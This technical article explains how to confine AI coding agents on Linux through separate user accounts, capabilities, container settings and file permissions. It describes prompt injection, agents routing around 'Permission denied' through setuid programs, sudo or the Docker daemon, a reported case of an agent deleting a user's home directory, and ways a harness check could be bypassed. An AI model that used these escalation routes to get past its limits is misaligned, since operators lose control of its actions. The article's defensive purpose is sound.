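# Least privilege for AI agent processes on Linux: unprivileged users, capabilities, and the ptrace, mount and setuid system calls

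## What an agent process is and how Linux decides what it may do

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the rights its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the rule its classic wording. The rule now also applies to AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to reach a goal set by a user. Coding agents usually have a tool for running shell commands, and on Linux each command becomes an ordinary process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, decides which files that process may open, which other processes it may touch and which system settings it may change. It applies the same rules whether a person or a model chose the command. Limiting an agent is therefore largely a matter of using controls that Linux already applies to people and services: the user account a process runs under, the units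 into which Linux divides the administrator's power, and a few restrictions that a process can impose on itself but cannot later remove.

### From model output to a running process

A language model produces only text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns this text into action. A program on the user's machine assembles a list of messages (the request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools) and sends it to the model, which returns a structured response. If the response contains a tool call, such as a request to run `make test`, the program extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the call, appends the output to the list and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its step limit.

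The program that runs this loop is the harness. It calls the model, holds the keys and settings, and starts the agent processes, which are all the processes that carry out the agent's actions, such as the shell, a compiler that the shell starts, or a script that the model wrote. The model often runs on someone else's servers. In *Quine* (Ke, 2026), a design for running agents as plain Unix processes, a local host process keeps all the state and executes the tools, while the remote model retains nothing between calls. Limits on the Linux machine change what happens when the harness acts on the model's output, but not the output itself.

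A system call is a request from a process to the kernel, and it is the only regular way for a process to open a file, start a program or send data over a network. The harness starts a shell with two system calls. The first, fork, creates a child process as a copy of the harness. The second, execve, replaces the program in that child with the shell.

At fork, the child also gets a copy of all the harness's credentials, the numbers the kernel uses to identify whom a process acts for. Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* lists four user IDs (UIDs) for each process. The real UID determines who owns the process. The kernel uses the effective UID for most permission decisions. The saved UID lets some programs switch between two identities. The filesystem UID, which normally equals the effective one, is used when the process opens files. Each has a counterpart for groups, and a process can also belong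 to supplementary groups. At execve, the real IDs and supplementary groups stay the same, but the effective and saved IDs may change, for example when the process runs a set-user-ID program (an executable that runs with its owner's UID, whoever starts it). UID 0 is root, the administrator.

So a shell has the harness's identity unless something changes it on the way, and so do the commands the shell starts. They can also inherit environment variables, which, as Ke points out, survive both fork and execve. A harness that reads its secret key from an environment variable and does not clear it therefore gives a copy to every command the model asks for. Open files can be inherited in the same way. Ke's runtime uses this on purpose to give each shell three extra open channels for the agent's input, output and error messages, but a file that a harness leaves open by accident can be inherited too.

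### An example host

As an example, a Linux host has a software project in `/srv/project`. A harness runs on the host and holds an API key, the secret string the model's provider uses to identify and bill the customer. A shell runs the agent's commands in the project directory. A second program, a proxy, holds the credentials for the team's code repository. When the agent fetches or pushes code, its command goes to the proxy, which adds the credentials and forwards the request.

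Suppose a developer starts all three programs from one login. All three then run as UID 1000, and only UID 1000 may read the files that hold the key and the credentials. The proxy exists so that the shell never needs the repository credentials, but the shell can still open the file that holds them, because the kernel compares the process's UID with the file owner's and finds a match. Dividing the work among three programs has so far added very little protection. Pirch and colleagues call agents of the OpenClaw type (open-source assistants with access to a user's files and accounts) a prime target because of this combination of API keys, account credentials and local files.

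### The order of the kernel's checks

When an agent process tries to open `/srv/project/config.yml` for writing, its seccomp filter, if it has one, runs before any other check. A seccomp filter is a small program that allows or refuses system calls. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says the purpose is to reduce how much of the kernel an application can reach, but it also states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." The filter receives the call's number and arguments but cannot follow pointers. Because a file name arrives as a pointer to text in memory, a filter can refuse every attempt to open a file but cannot single out one file by name.

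Next the kernel resolves the path, following the procedure in Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. It starts at the root directory if the name begins with a slash, looks up each component in turn, and requires search permission on every directory along the way. If the process lacks that permission on any of them, the call fails with "Permission denied", regardless of the permissions on the file itself. A home directory that only its owner may search therefore keeps other accounts from reaching anything below it.

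At the file itself, the source code of the Linux kernel fixes the order in a function named `inode_permission()`:

1. If the request is for writing, the kernel refuses when the filesystem is read-only or the file carries the "immutable" flag.
2. It compares the process's filesystem UID with the file's owner. On a match, the owner's three permission bits (read, write, execute) settle the question. Otherwise an access control list decides, if the file has one that applies, and failing that the bits for the file's group or for everybody else.
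3. If those permissions refuse, the kernel looks for a capability that overrides the refusal. A capability is one of the named units into which Linux splits root's power. CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH is enough for reading. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE is enough for reading and writing, and for executing any file that has at least one execute bit set.
4. It applies any limits on which devices the process's control group may use.
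5. It calls the security modules, such as SELinux, which enforce rules that an administrator has set for the whole system.

Security modules can deny access but, with one exception, cannot grant access the kernel would refuse. Smalley, Fraser and Vance, in *Linux Security Modules*, describe the framework as a set of hooks, which are calls to outside functions at critical points in the kernel's code. Wright and colleagues (2002), in *LSM Design*, explain that a module may deny access the kernel was about to grant, but the kernel does not consult the module about requests it would refuse anyway. They chose this for simplicity, since the kernel abandons many requests early and a module able to reverse every refusal would have needed many more hooks. The exception is capabilities, which exist to permit what the ordinary permissions forbid.

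The result fits on one line. Once the path walk has succeeded, the kernel grants access only if

F ∧ W ∧ (P ∨ C) ∧ D ∧ M

where F means that the seccomp filter lets the call through, W that the request does not write to something read-only or immutable, P that the ownership and permission rules allow it, C that the process holds an overriding capability, D that the device rules allow it, and M that no security module objects. C is the only term that stands behind an "or". A further filter or module can only take access away, whereas a capability can turn a refusal into a grant. An agent process without capabilities has only what P gives it. If it holds CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, P stops mattering, and the file permissions on the example host protect neither the API key nor anything else. (Saltzer and Schroeder also use the word "capability", but for an unforgeable ticket to one particular object,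 which is a different idea.)

W applies even to root at the moment of the check. But Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* says that CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE lets a process change the immutable flag and CAP_SYS_ADMIN lets it mount filesystems. A process with both capabilities can therefore often clear the flag or remount the filesystem as writable, and then write.

Some system calls have no file owner to compare with, so the kernel checks for a capability more or less directly. Mounting a filesystem requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, switching to an arbitrary UID requires CAP_SETUID, and tracing arbitrary processes requires CAP_SYS_PTRACE. The seccomp filter still runs before this check. Other security modules can still refuse the call, since the capability logic is itself a module and, as Smalley and colleagues note, the first one the kernel registers.

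Linux compares a file's owner and permission bits when a process opens the file, and does not repeat the check for each later read. Saltzer and Schroeder asked designers to check every access to every object, and to be suspicious of any scheme that remembers the result of an earlier check. An open file is such a remembered result. If the agent's harness opens its key file and the shell inherits the open file, the shell can still read the key after it is moved to another UID.

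### Containers and the host

Many agents run their commands in a container, which is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but are confined by namespaces and other limits. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one resource. With a mount namespace the group has its own tree of files, and with a process-ID namespace it has its own list of processes. A user namespace has its own UIDs and capabilities, so a process can be root inside it without being root on the host.

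A process that gains rights inside a container still needs a separate step to reach the host. Suppose that on the example host only the shell runs in a container, and an agent process there becomes root. It now controls the container's files and processes. To reach the harness and the proxy, which run outside the container, it also needs a flaw in the shared kernel, a host directory mounted into the container, or a capability that the container's limits fail to confine. If the developer had put the harness in the same container, the process could have used root to take the API key without reaching the host.

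How much easier the first event makes the second depends heavily on whether the container has its own user namespace. Without one, root in the container is also UID 0 to the host's kernel, and only the remaining restrictions limit it. With one, its capabilities apply only to resources that belong to that namespace. Andy Lutomirski's Linux kernel patch for CVE-2014-4014 fixed a flaw in how the kernel tested this. The patch made the kernel check that a file's UID and GID (group number) both map to IDs in the namespace before a capability held there applies to the file.

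### Least privilege for a program that nobody has written yet

Saltzer and Schroeder want every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They say this mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. They argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, which people may not notice.

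A developer can work out which privileges a conventional program needs by reading its code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method fails for agents because there is no fixed program to analyse. An agent in effect writes many programs as it runs, based on a request that may be vague and may change. The paper's example is a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting site. The least privilege for that job is permission to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the next request is for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write.

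An operator cannot set an agent's exact minimum permissions in advance, because they are unknown until the task arrives and often after that. But the case for some limit is stronger, since nobody can review the code before it runs. Kernel permissions are a reasonable place to set that limit, although they cannot express the task. Linux can keep the shell from accessing the credentials file, but it cannot restrict the agent to issue 745. That rule belongs in something like the proxy, which handles requests in terms of repositories and issues. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, which suits a setting where the minimum permissions can only be approximated.

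### Mistakes, injected instructions and workarounds

The simplest case to handle is an honest mistake, such as the agent running a clean-up command with the wrong path, or a test script that deletes more than its own temporary files. Nobody is trying to get around the limits, so ordinary ones work well. If the agent's account cannot write outside `/srv/project`, the mistake can only damage files in that directory. The 1975 paper presents least privilege mainly as a way to limit the damage from such accidents.

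An attacker can also steer an agent through prompt injection, by placing instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a comment in a repository, which the model then follows. Christodorescu and colleagues see no easy way to train this out, because agents have to take some instructions from what they read, such as a tool's documentation. They compare the problem to programs that load new code while running, which is usually handled by confining the new code. They class several of their eleven case studies of attacks as violations of least privilege, including one in which a coding agent leaked secrets. Safeguards in the harness protect against such attacks less well than they appear to. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents and found that all of them mix trusted and untrusted text in the model's input and enforce file access at the same privilege level as the code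 that processes the input. A kernel check does not share that weakness, as long as the agent process cannot change the check.

An agent may also work around an obstacle with no attacker involved. When a command fails with "Permission denied", the agent may try another way to finish its task, such as a different tool, a set-user-ID program, or a background service that will do the job on request. This tests the limits more than a mistake does, because the agent may keep trying and needs only one route that someone forgot to close. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mechanism that cannot be defeated directly can still be defeated by waiting for a failure or searching for an error in the implementation, and that nobody can reliably say how long such a search will take. An agent that can run hundreds of commands in an afternoon probably shortens the search.

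The kernel treats the three cases alike because it compares credentials, not motives. The operator therefore doesn't have to guess which case applies, but the kernel also allows any action within the agent's rights in all three, including planting bad code in `/srv/project` on an injected instruction. On the example host as the developer first set it up, with UID 1000 everywhere, those rights include reading the API key.

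## Running the agent under its own unprivileged user account

Giving the shell on the example host its own UID is the simplest way to keep it from accessing the API key and the repository credentials. Running the agent as an ordinary user instead of root is a separate, weaker measure, because most of what is worth stealing on a developer's machine belongs to the developer's account.

### What a nonzero UID stops

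A process with a nonzero UID normally holds no capabilities. Linux man-pages list the capability behind each privileged operation, and that list shows what an ordinary account cannot do:

- **Write to system files.** `/etc/passwd` belongs to root, and its permission bits let everybody else only read it. Overriding them takes CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE.
- **Load a kernel module.** This takes CAP_SYS_MODULE. A module runs inside the kernel, so it could switch off every other limit.
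- **Signal another user's processes.** A signal can stop or kill a process. With a minor exception, the sender's real or effective UID must equal the target's real or saved UID, unless the sender holds CAP_KILL.
- **Give files away, reboot or set the clock.** These take CAP_CHOWN, CAP_SYS_BOOT and CAP_SYS_TIME.

None of this protects the account's own files. Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) lists what an agent running under one developer's login could reach: cloud and Kubernetes credentials, SSH keys, settings files with secrets from dozens of customers, scripts that log in to databases, an email program, and a browser signed in everywhere. The agent could also run commands as root with sudo, without a password if the developer had typed it recently. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists similar files to keep away from an agent, including plaintext Git passwords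 and package-registry tokens. On a typical machine, a process running under the developer's UID can read all of them.

An agent running under the user's own account can also delete the user's files. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts a December 2025 Reddit post in which a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up packages in an old repository. It ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, whose last argument is the user's home directory. Under a separate account, `~` would have meant the agent's own home directory. The machine was a Mac, but file ownership works the same way there. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now checks for `rm` and `rmdir` commands aimed at the home directory and, depending on the mode, asks the user, consults a second model or refuses. Because that check is part of the harness and looks for particular commands,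 a script that deletes the same files through a Python function would probably get past it, but the kernel would still compare UIDs.

Running the agent under its own account does not limit its network access or stop it from reading world-readable files. On most systems, the agent can also use `ps` to see the command lines of other users' processes, including any secrets passed as arguments. A separate UID does make network rules easier to write, because the Linux firewall can match outgoing traffic by the UID of the process that sent it.

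### The example host with one UID and with four

In the first arrangement, the developer, the harness, the proxy and the shell all share UID 1000. In the second, the developer keeps 1000, the harness gets 1001, the proxy 1002 and the shell 1003.

The second arrangement also depends on file permissions. The last three digits of a file's mode set the permissions for the owner, the group and everybody else. Each digit is the sum of 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute (or search, on a directory). The API key file belongs to 1001 and has mode 0600, so only the harness can read or write it. The repository credentials belong to 1002 and have the same mode. The developer's home directory has mode 0700, which Illuminated Computing also uses. The developer and the shell share a group that can write to `/srv/project`.

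| What the shell tries to reach | One shared UID | Separate UIDs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API key file | Read and write | No access |
| Repository credentials | Read and write | No access |
| Developer's SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser data | Read and write | No access |
| `/srv/project` | Read and write | Read and write, through the group |
| System files in `/etc` | Read most, write none | Read most, write none |
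| Harness and proxy processes | Can stop or kill them | Cannot signal them |
| Developer's other processes | Can stop or kill them | Cannot signal them |
| Its own processes | Can stop or kill them | Can stop or kill them |
| The team's repository | Directly, with the stolen credentials | Only through the proxy |

The rows on signals matter even without an attacker. If the harness runs on Node.js and shares a UID with the agent, an agent that runs `pkill node` to stop a test server also kills the harness. A shared UID may also let the shell read the key from the harness's memory, so moving the key out of a file may not be enough to protect it.

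The last row shows the limit of the second arrangement. The shell can no longer copy the repository credentials, but it can still use them through the proxy, which will forward a bad push like any other unless it has rules about branches or repositories. Anthropic recommends running this kind of proxy outside the agent's boundary and adds that it can restrict destinations and log requests.

Separate UIDs also make the launch more complicated. The harness, running as UID 1001, cannot switch a child process to UID 1003 without CAP_SETUID. It needs a launcher that starts with root privileges, such as sudo with a rule that lets the harness run commands only as the agent's account. The agent's account gets no sudo rights. The harness also cannot kill a runaway command running as UID 1003, so the launcher has to provide a way to stop commands.

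The launcher can easily expose secrets that separate UIDs would otherwise protect. *Running Claude Code as yourself* describes a wrapper that starts the agent under an account called `aicoder` using `sudo -u aicoder -E`. The `-E` option carries over the caller's environment variables, so the guide warns against keeping API tokens in them. A harness key held in one of those variables would reach the shell.

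### Where the harness's own tools run

Many harnesses read and edit files directly, without starting a shell. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains that Claude Code's Read, Edit and Write tools access files with the permissions of the user who runs the program, even when a sandbox confines shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* confirms this and says that hooks and MCP servers (programs that give the agent more tools) also run outside the command sandbox.

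On the example host, if a model uses the harness to read the API key file, the read therefore runs as UID 1001, which owns the file. Only a rule in the harness could block it. For the kernel to block it, the operator has to turn off the built-in file tools or have a helper run them under UID 1003.

Illuminated Computing and the `aicoder` wrapper take the easier approach of running the whole harness under the agent's account. This protects the developer's files but lets the agent read the harness's key. The proxy can also solve this problem by adding the model provider's key to outgoing requests, as Anthropic suggests, so that the harness no longer needs a key. This two-account setup then provides most of the protection of three accounts and is probably the better choice for a single developer.

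Some products already create a dedicated account. NVIDIA's NemoClaw package runs the agent as a non-root sandbox user, according to the company's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026). On Windows, OpenAI's preferred sandbox for its Codex agent uses dedicated lower-privilege users, but the fallback does not. InfoQ (2026) reports that the fallback came first and that the later design creates local accounts including CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, whose names suggest that the network rules depend on the account. Anthropic's comparison of six ways to isolate Claude Code does not list a separate user account, so Claude Code users on Linux have to set one up themselves.

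### Sharing the project directory

A new file belongs to the UID of the process that created it. Its permissions depend on the umask, a per-process setting that removes bits from the mode the program asked for:

mode = requested mode AND NOT umask

Most programs pass mode 0666 when creating a file and 0777 when creating a directory. The common umask 0022 reduces these to 0644 and 0755, so the group can read but not write. Suppose the agent creates a directory `src/parser` and a file in it. The developer can read the file but cannot edit it, and cannot delete it either, because deletion requires write permission on the directory. The same restrictions apply to the agent for files and directories the developer creates.

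ApostropheCMS's *How to be more productive with Claude Code, part 1* describes the usual way to share files between a developer's account and an agent's. The setup has two accounts, `human` and `ai`, in a group called `devteam`, which owns a workspace directory under `/srv`. Running `chmod g+s` on the directory sets its set-group-ID bit, so new files inside take the directory's group instead of their creator's. Both accounts use umask 0007, which gives new files mode 0660 and new directories 0770. This umask does little harm in the home directories, because files there belong to a private group with one member.

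A few details tend to go wrong. The ApostropheCMS guide sets the umask in `.bashrc`, which works when someone logs in to the account and starts the agent from that shell, because child processes inherit the umask. A harness that starts its own non-interactive shells from elsewhere bypasses `.bashrc`, so the launcher must set the umask. A default access control list on the directory is an alternative, since new files inherit its entries and the kernel ignores the umask for them. Files moved in from another directory keep their old group and mode. Git does not work in a repository that belongs to another account until the user lists it as safe.

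Making the directory world-writable is quicker, but it gives every other account on the machine write access. OpenAI rejected a similar shortcut on Windows, where marking a workspace "low integrity" would have let all low-integrity processes, not just Codex, write to the developer's checkout.

A shared directory also lets the agent's code run as the developer. If the agent edits a Makefile and the developer later runs `make`, the agent's commands run as UID 1000, with access to everything in the developer's home directory. Git hooks, scripts that Git runs at certain events, create the same risk. In its sandboxing guide, Anthropic warns of this risk for shell startup files and directories in `$PATH`. Separate UIDs cannot prevent it. Giving the agent its own clone reduces the risk because the developer can review commits before merging them and cloning does not copy hooks. A separate clone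 also removes the ownership problems, but it uses more disk space and adds a step to each exchange.

### Arrangements that hand root back

An account with a nonzero UID can still become root with one command if, for example, it has passwordless sudo. *Developer Machine Sandboxing* warns that the default base images for development containers ship with passwordless sudo, and recommends disabling it or choosing a user without sudo access. A kernel flag that stops programs from gaining privileges when they start would also block it. Rules that limit sudo to certain commands are often weaker than they look. An agent that may install system packages through sudo can in effect run anything as root, because the package manager runs each package's installation scripts as root.

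Membership of the `docker` group has the same effect, without a password or sudo. Docker starts containers through a daemon, a background service that normally runs as root. The daemon takes requests over a Unix socket, a communication endpoint with a file name and ordinary file permissions, and members of the group can write to that socket. Docker's installation guide says the group "grants root-level privileges". According to Docker's security documentation, this is because the daemon will share any host directory with a container, including the root directory, and the container can then change the host's files without restriction.

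The kernel checks only that the agent process has permission to write to the socket. The daemon then does the work, and the kernel checks the daemon's credentials instead of the agent's. The agent's UID, its missing capabilities and the 0700 mode on the developer's home directory therefore don't limit what it can do through the daemon.

Mounting the Docker socket into a container gives the container the same power. *Developer Machine Sandboxing* says never to do it. *ai-jail*, a sandbox wrapper for coding agents, leaves the socket out by default and warns that enabling it bypasses the wrapper's other file restrictions. Mounting it read-only does not help, because sending a request does not modify the socket file. Anthropic's sample container configuration mounts its proxy's socket read-only and relies on the agent being able to communicate through it. A Docker daemon that listens on a network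 port is no safer. Docker notes that containers may be able to reach the port even when a firewall keeps other machines out.

Processes that are already running keep the group in their credentials after the account is removed from it. Docker's guide warns that the user has to log out completely, because opening a new terminal is not enough. The guide also describes a group password that the user types to get a Docker-enabled shell, but says this does not stop malicious code running as the same user, which can alter the user's shell settings and wait for the user to type the password. A sudo password has the same weakness if the agent shares the developer's UID.

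An agent that needs to build containers can have its own Docker daemon, run without root privileges in Docker's rootless mode. Under the agent's UID, the daemon can do roughly what the agent could do anyway, but under the developer's UID it would expose the developer's files. *ai-jail* describes a similar risk with the developer's service manager, the systemd process that starts background programs for a login. An agent that can reach this process can use it to start a program outside the sandbox.

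### UID 0 in an ordinary container

Root in a container without its own user namespace is UID 0 to the host's kernel, because user IDs inside the container aren't mapped to different ones outside. Docker's documentation describes user namespaces as available but not enabled by default, and Datadog's *Containers should not share the host's user namespaces* also lists the shared namespace as the default.

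Container root has less power than host root because Docker removes most of its capabilities and gives it a separate view of files and processes. But if the operator mounts a host directory into the container and a file there belongs to root with mode 0600, the container's root process can read and write that file even with no capabilities, because it matches the file's owner. Files that container root creates in a mounted project directory also belong to root on the host, and the developer often first notices this when an ordinary `rm` fails.

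Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* says the best way to prevent privilege escalation from within a container is to run the application as an unprivileged user. If a process must run as root inside the container, it recommends mapping that root user to a less privileged UID on the host.

The choice of UID also matters. Visual Studio Code's *Add a non-root user to a container* explains that on Linux a mounted file has the same owner and group numbers inside the container as outside. Most images use UID 1000 because the first user on a machine typically gets that number, so the permissions match. Anthropic's sample configuration also runs as 1000. This avoids permission problems with mounted files, but on the example host UID 1000 belongs to the developer, so a process that escaped from the container with its UID unchanged could read the developer's SSH keys. Using an unused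 UID and a shared group takes a little more setup but gives an escaped process access to much less.

### When agent tools refuse to run as root

On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to start as root or under sudo in `bypassPermissions` mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. The flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` also selects this mode. Claude Code skips the root check inside what Anthropic calls a recognized sandbox. Anthropic's documentation describes no such refusal for the other modes, so an operator should not expect a warning when Claude Code starts as root with its approval prompts on.

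Anthropic's *Development containers* tells users to confirm that the container's account is not root before they use the flag. Its minimal example uses Microsoft's Ubuntu image for development containers, and *Developer Machine Sandboxing* says images of this kind come with passwordless sudo. A Claude Code process in such a container can pass the root check and still become root with its first command. A developer's ordinary account, which holds all their keys and tokens, also passes. The check prevents a careless launch as root, but it doesn't test whether the account can become root later or whose files it owns. Running `id` and `sudo -n -l` from the agent's own shell provides some of this information by showing its UID, its groups and any commands it may run through sudo without a password.

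## How Linux capabilities are held, passed on and dropped

The kernel keeps five sets of capabilities for each thread (one line of execution within a process) and recalculates them whenever the process runs a new program. The `id` command shows a process's UID and groups but not these sets. An agent process under an ordinary UID normally starts with no usable capabilities. Whether it can gain any later depends mostly on its bounding set, one of the five, which contains every capability in an ordinary Linux login.

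### Where the sets came from

In traditional Unix, a process with effective UID 0 bypassed the kernel's permission checks, and every other process was subject to all of them. Linux 2.2, released in 1999, divided root's privileges into units called capabilities, which a process can switch on and off separately. The design follows the withdrawn POSIX.1e draft, and no standard covers capabilities today.

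According to Linux man-pages, a full implementation of capabilities needs kernel checks for the right capability at each privileged operation, system calls that read and change a thread's capability sets, and a way to attach capabilities to an executable file. Linux could not attach capabilities to files until version 2.6.24 in 2008. Version 2.6.25 then gave each thread its own bounding set, replacing a single set for the whole machine. A process under an ordinary UID still had no easy way to pass a capability to a program it started, because the program's file also had to have that capability attached. The ambient set, added in Linux 4.3 in 2015, removed that requirement.

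Current kernels have 41 capabilities. The three newest (CAP_BPF, CAP_PERFMON and CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE) cover operations that used to need CAP_SYS_ADMIN, although CAP_SYS_ADMIN still permits them.

### The five sets of a thread

- The effective set holds the capabilities that count when the kernel checks a permission. If CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE is missing here, the thread cannot override file permissions, whatever its other sets contain.
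- The permitted set holds the capabilities that the thread may move into its effective set. A thread can take a capability out of the effective set and put it back as often as it likes, as long as the capability stays permitted.
- The inheritable set survives when the thread runs a new program, but normally the new program gets a capability from it only if the program's file lists the same one.
- The bounding set limits which capabilities running a program can grant. It grants nothing itself.
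- The ambient set passes capabilities on to ordinary programs whose files carry no mark. A capability can be ambient only while it is both permitted and inheritable, and the kernel removes it from the ambient set as soon as it leaves either of the others.

A forked child gets a copy of all five of its parent's capability sets. The kernel changes these sets at execve by combining the thread's sets with those of the file.

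### Capabilities attached to a file

An executable file can have its own permitted and inheritable capability sets. The kernel grants the file's permitted capabilities, limited by the bounding set, to whoever runs the program. It grants the file's inheritable capabilities only to a thread that already has them in its own inheritable set. The file's "effective" setting is a single bit. If it is on, the program starts with its new capabilities already effective; otherwise, the program has to raise them itself.

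The `setcap` command writes these sets and `getcap` displays them. They are stored in an extended attribute of the file, a metadata field named `security.capability`, and writing it requires CAP_SETFCAP. Anything that can write such attributes on the host can therefore grant privileges there. Docker Engine 29.9.3 fixed a flaw in BuildKit, Docker's image builder, that let a client with access to BuildKit's control interface set extended attributes on files outside BuildKit's own directory. Docker warned that this could give programs on the host elevated privileges.

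When a program with file capabilities runs, the kernel applies the bounding set of the thread running it, not of the thread that set the capabilities. Root in an ordinary Docker container holds CAP_SETFCAP, so it can set capabilities on a program in a mounted project directory. If somebody then runs that program on the host, the host process's full bounding set applies instead of the container's smaller one. Mounting the shared filesystem on the host with the `nosuid` option prevents this, because the kernel then ignores file capabilities. Giving the container its own user namespace also prevents it, because the kernel records that namespace in the file's capability attribute and grants the capabilities only inside it.

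### The calculation at execve

In the formulas below, P is one of the thread's capability sets before execve, P' is the same set afterwards, and F is one of the file's capability sets. The & operator keeps only the capabilities found in both sets, and | combines the two sets.

```
P'(ambient)     = 0 if the file is privileged, otherwise P(ambient)

P'(permitted)   = (F(inheritable) & P(inheritable))
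                | (F(permitted) & P(bounding))
                | P'(ambient)

P'(effective)   = P'(permitted) if the file's effective bit is set,
                  otherwise P'(ambient)

P'(inheritable) = P(inheritable)
P'(bounding)    = P(bounding)
```

For the ambient rule, a file is privileged if it has capabilities or has the set-user-ID or set-group-ID bit.

The formula for P'(permitted) does not include the old permitted set. For an ordinary program such as `make`, both file capability sets are empty, so the formula's first two terms are empty and only the ambient capabilities remain. A process with a nonzero UID therefore loses all its other capabilities when it runs such a program.

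The bounding set masks only F(permitted), not the inheritable or ambient term, so a process with an empty bounding set can still receive capabilities through those two terms.

Root follows a different rule, which preserves the traditional behaviour of UID 0. If the real or effective UID is 0 after any set-user-ID change, the kernel ignores the file's actual sets and treats both as full. If the effective UID is 0, it also treats the file's effective bit as on. The result for a root process, or for an ordinary process that runs a set-user-ID-root program, is much shorter:

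```
P'(permitted) = P(inheritable) | P(bounding)
P'(effective) = P'(permitted)
```

The ambient set drops out because everything in it is also in the inheritable set.

The one exception is a set-user-ID-root program that also has file capabilities. When an ordinary user runs it, the process becomes UID 0 but gets only the capabilities the file grants. An administrator can attach empty capability sets to such a program, which then changes the UID to 0 and confers no capabilities.

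### Docker's default mask

The kernel displays each capability set as a hexadecimal number in `/proc/self/status`. Project Atomic (2016), a container project sponsored by Red Hat, shows how to read the sets with `grep Cap /proc/self/status`. The output has five lines: CapInh (inheritable), CapPrm (permitted), CapEff (effective), CapBnd (bounding) and CapAmb (ambient). For root in a default Docker container, the permitted, effective and bounding sets are all `00000000a80425fb`.

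Each capability has a number, and the bit with that number is 1 if the set contains it. One hexadecimal digit covers four capabilities, so the mask can be decoded from right to left:

| Digit | Bits set | Capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b | 0, 1, 3 | CAP_CHOWN, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, CAP_FOWNER |
| f | 4, 5, 6, 7 | CAP_FSETID, CAP_KILL, CAP_SETGID, CAP_SETUID |
| 5 | 8, 10 | CAP_SETPCAP, CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE |
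| 2 | 13 | CAP_NET_RAW |
| 4 | 18 | CAP_SYS_CHROOT |
| 0 | none | |
| 8 | 27 | CAP_MKNOD |
| a | 29, 31 | CAP_AUDIT_WRITE, CAP_SETFCAP |

That makes 14 of the 41. Among those missing are CAP_SYS_MODULE (bit 16), CAP_SYS_PTRACE (bit 19) and CAP_SYS_ADMIN (bit 21).

The command `capsh --decode=00000000a80425fb` also decodes the mask. *Docker Runtime Capabilities* (2019) shows its output, which contains these 14 names, and Red Hat gives the same list. Both sources are old by Docker's standards, but the default seems not to have changed since. The release notes for Docker Engine 29.0.1 to 29.10.1 mention no change to it. The notes don't include the list itself, so an operator who depends on it should check CapBnd in a new container.

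In Project Atomic's output, the inheritable set was also `a80425fb`. In February 2022, a developer at Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, changed the code so that containers start with an empty inheritable set, because the kernel itself never fills it. Under the old default, if a launcher inside the container tried to give up privileges by emptying only its bounding set, `a80425fb` would have stayed in the inheritable set, and a set-user-ID-root program would have brought all 14 capabilities back.

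### The same container with three different launches

Suppose first that an agent's shell runs as root in a default container, with an empty inheritable and ambient set. When it runs `make`, the root rule applies:

```
P'(permitted) = 0 | a80425fb = a80425fb
```

So `make` starts with the same 14 capabilities as the shell. It would do so even if the shell had first dropped them from its permitted set, because for a root process the calculation uses the bounding set, not the old permitted set.

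Now suppose that the operator starts the container with `-u 1000`. The permitted and effective sets are empty, but the bounding set is still `a80425fb`. Running `make` gives

```
P'(permitted) = (0 & 0) | (0 & a80425fb) | 0 = 0
```

Running a set-user-ID-root program, such as `su` or `sudo`, changes the effective UID to 0, which brings in the root rule:

```
P'(permitted) = 0 | a80425fb = a80425fb
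```

That program now holds everything that root in the container had. What the agent gains depends on what the program lets its caller do. If the image has passwordless `sudo`, the agent gets a root shell with all 14 capabilities. Otherwise, it would need to exploit a flaw in one of the set-user-ID programs. Project Atomic likewise says that the non-root user in such images "could potentially run with the same capabilities".

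Finally, suppose that the operator adds `--cap-drop=all`. All five lines in the status file are then zero, and a set-user-ID-root program gives

```
P'(permitted) = 0 | 0 = 0
```

The four results side by side:

| Agent process runs | Effective UID | Permitted and effective | Bounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any ordinary program, as root | 0 | `a80425fb` | `a80425fb` |
| An ordinary program, as UID 1000 | 1000 | 0 | `a80425fb` |
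| A set-user-ID-root program, as UID 1000 | 0 | `a80425fb` | `a80425fb` |
| The same program with an empty bounding set | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Project Atomic advises almost everybody who runs containers as a non-root user to use this option. Docker recommends removing every capability that the container's processes do not need. A coding agent that compiles and tests code usually needs none, although installing system packages inside the container may require several.

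On the example host from the earlier sections, the shell under UID 1003 has a full bounding set, inherited from the kernel's first process, rather than Docker's reduced one. Its CapBnd line is `000001ffffffffff`, which is 41 ones in binary. Its CapEff line is zero, as in the container with `-u 1000`, but a set-user-ID-root program on the host gets all 41 capabilities, including those for loading kernel modules and mounting filesystems.

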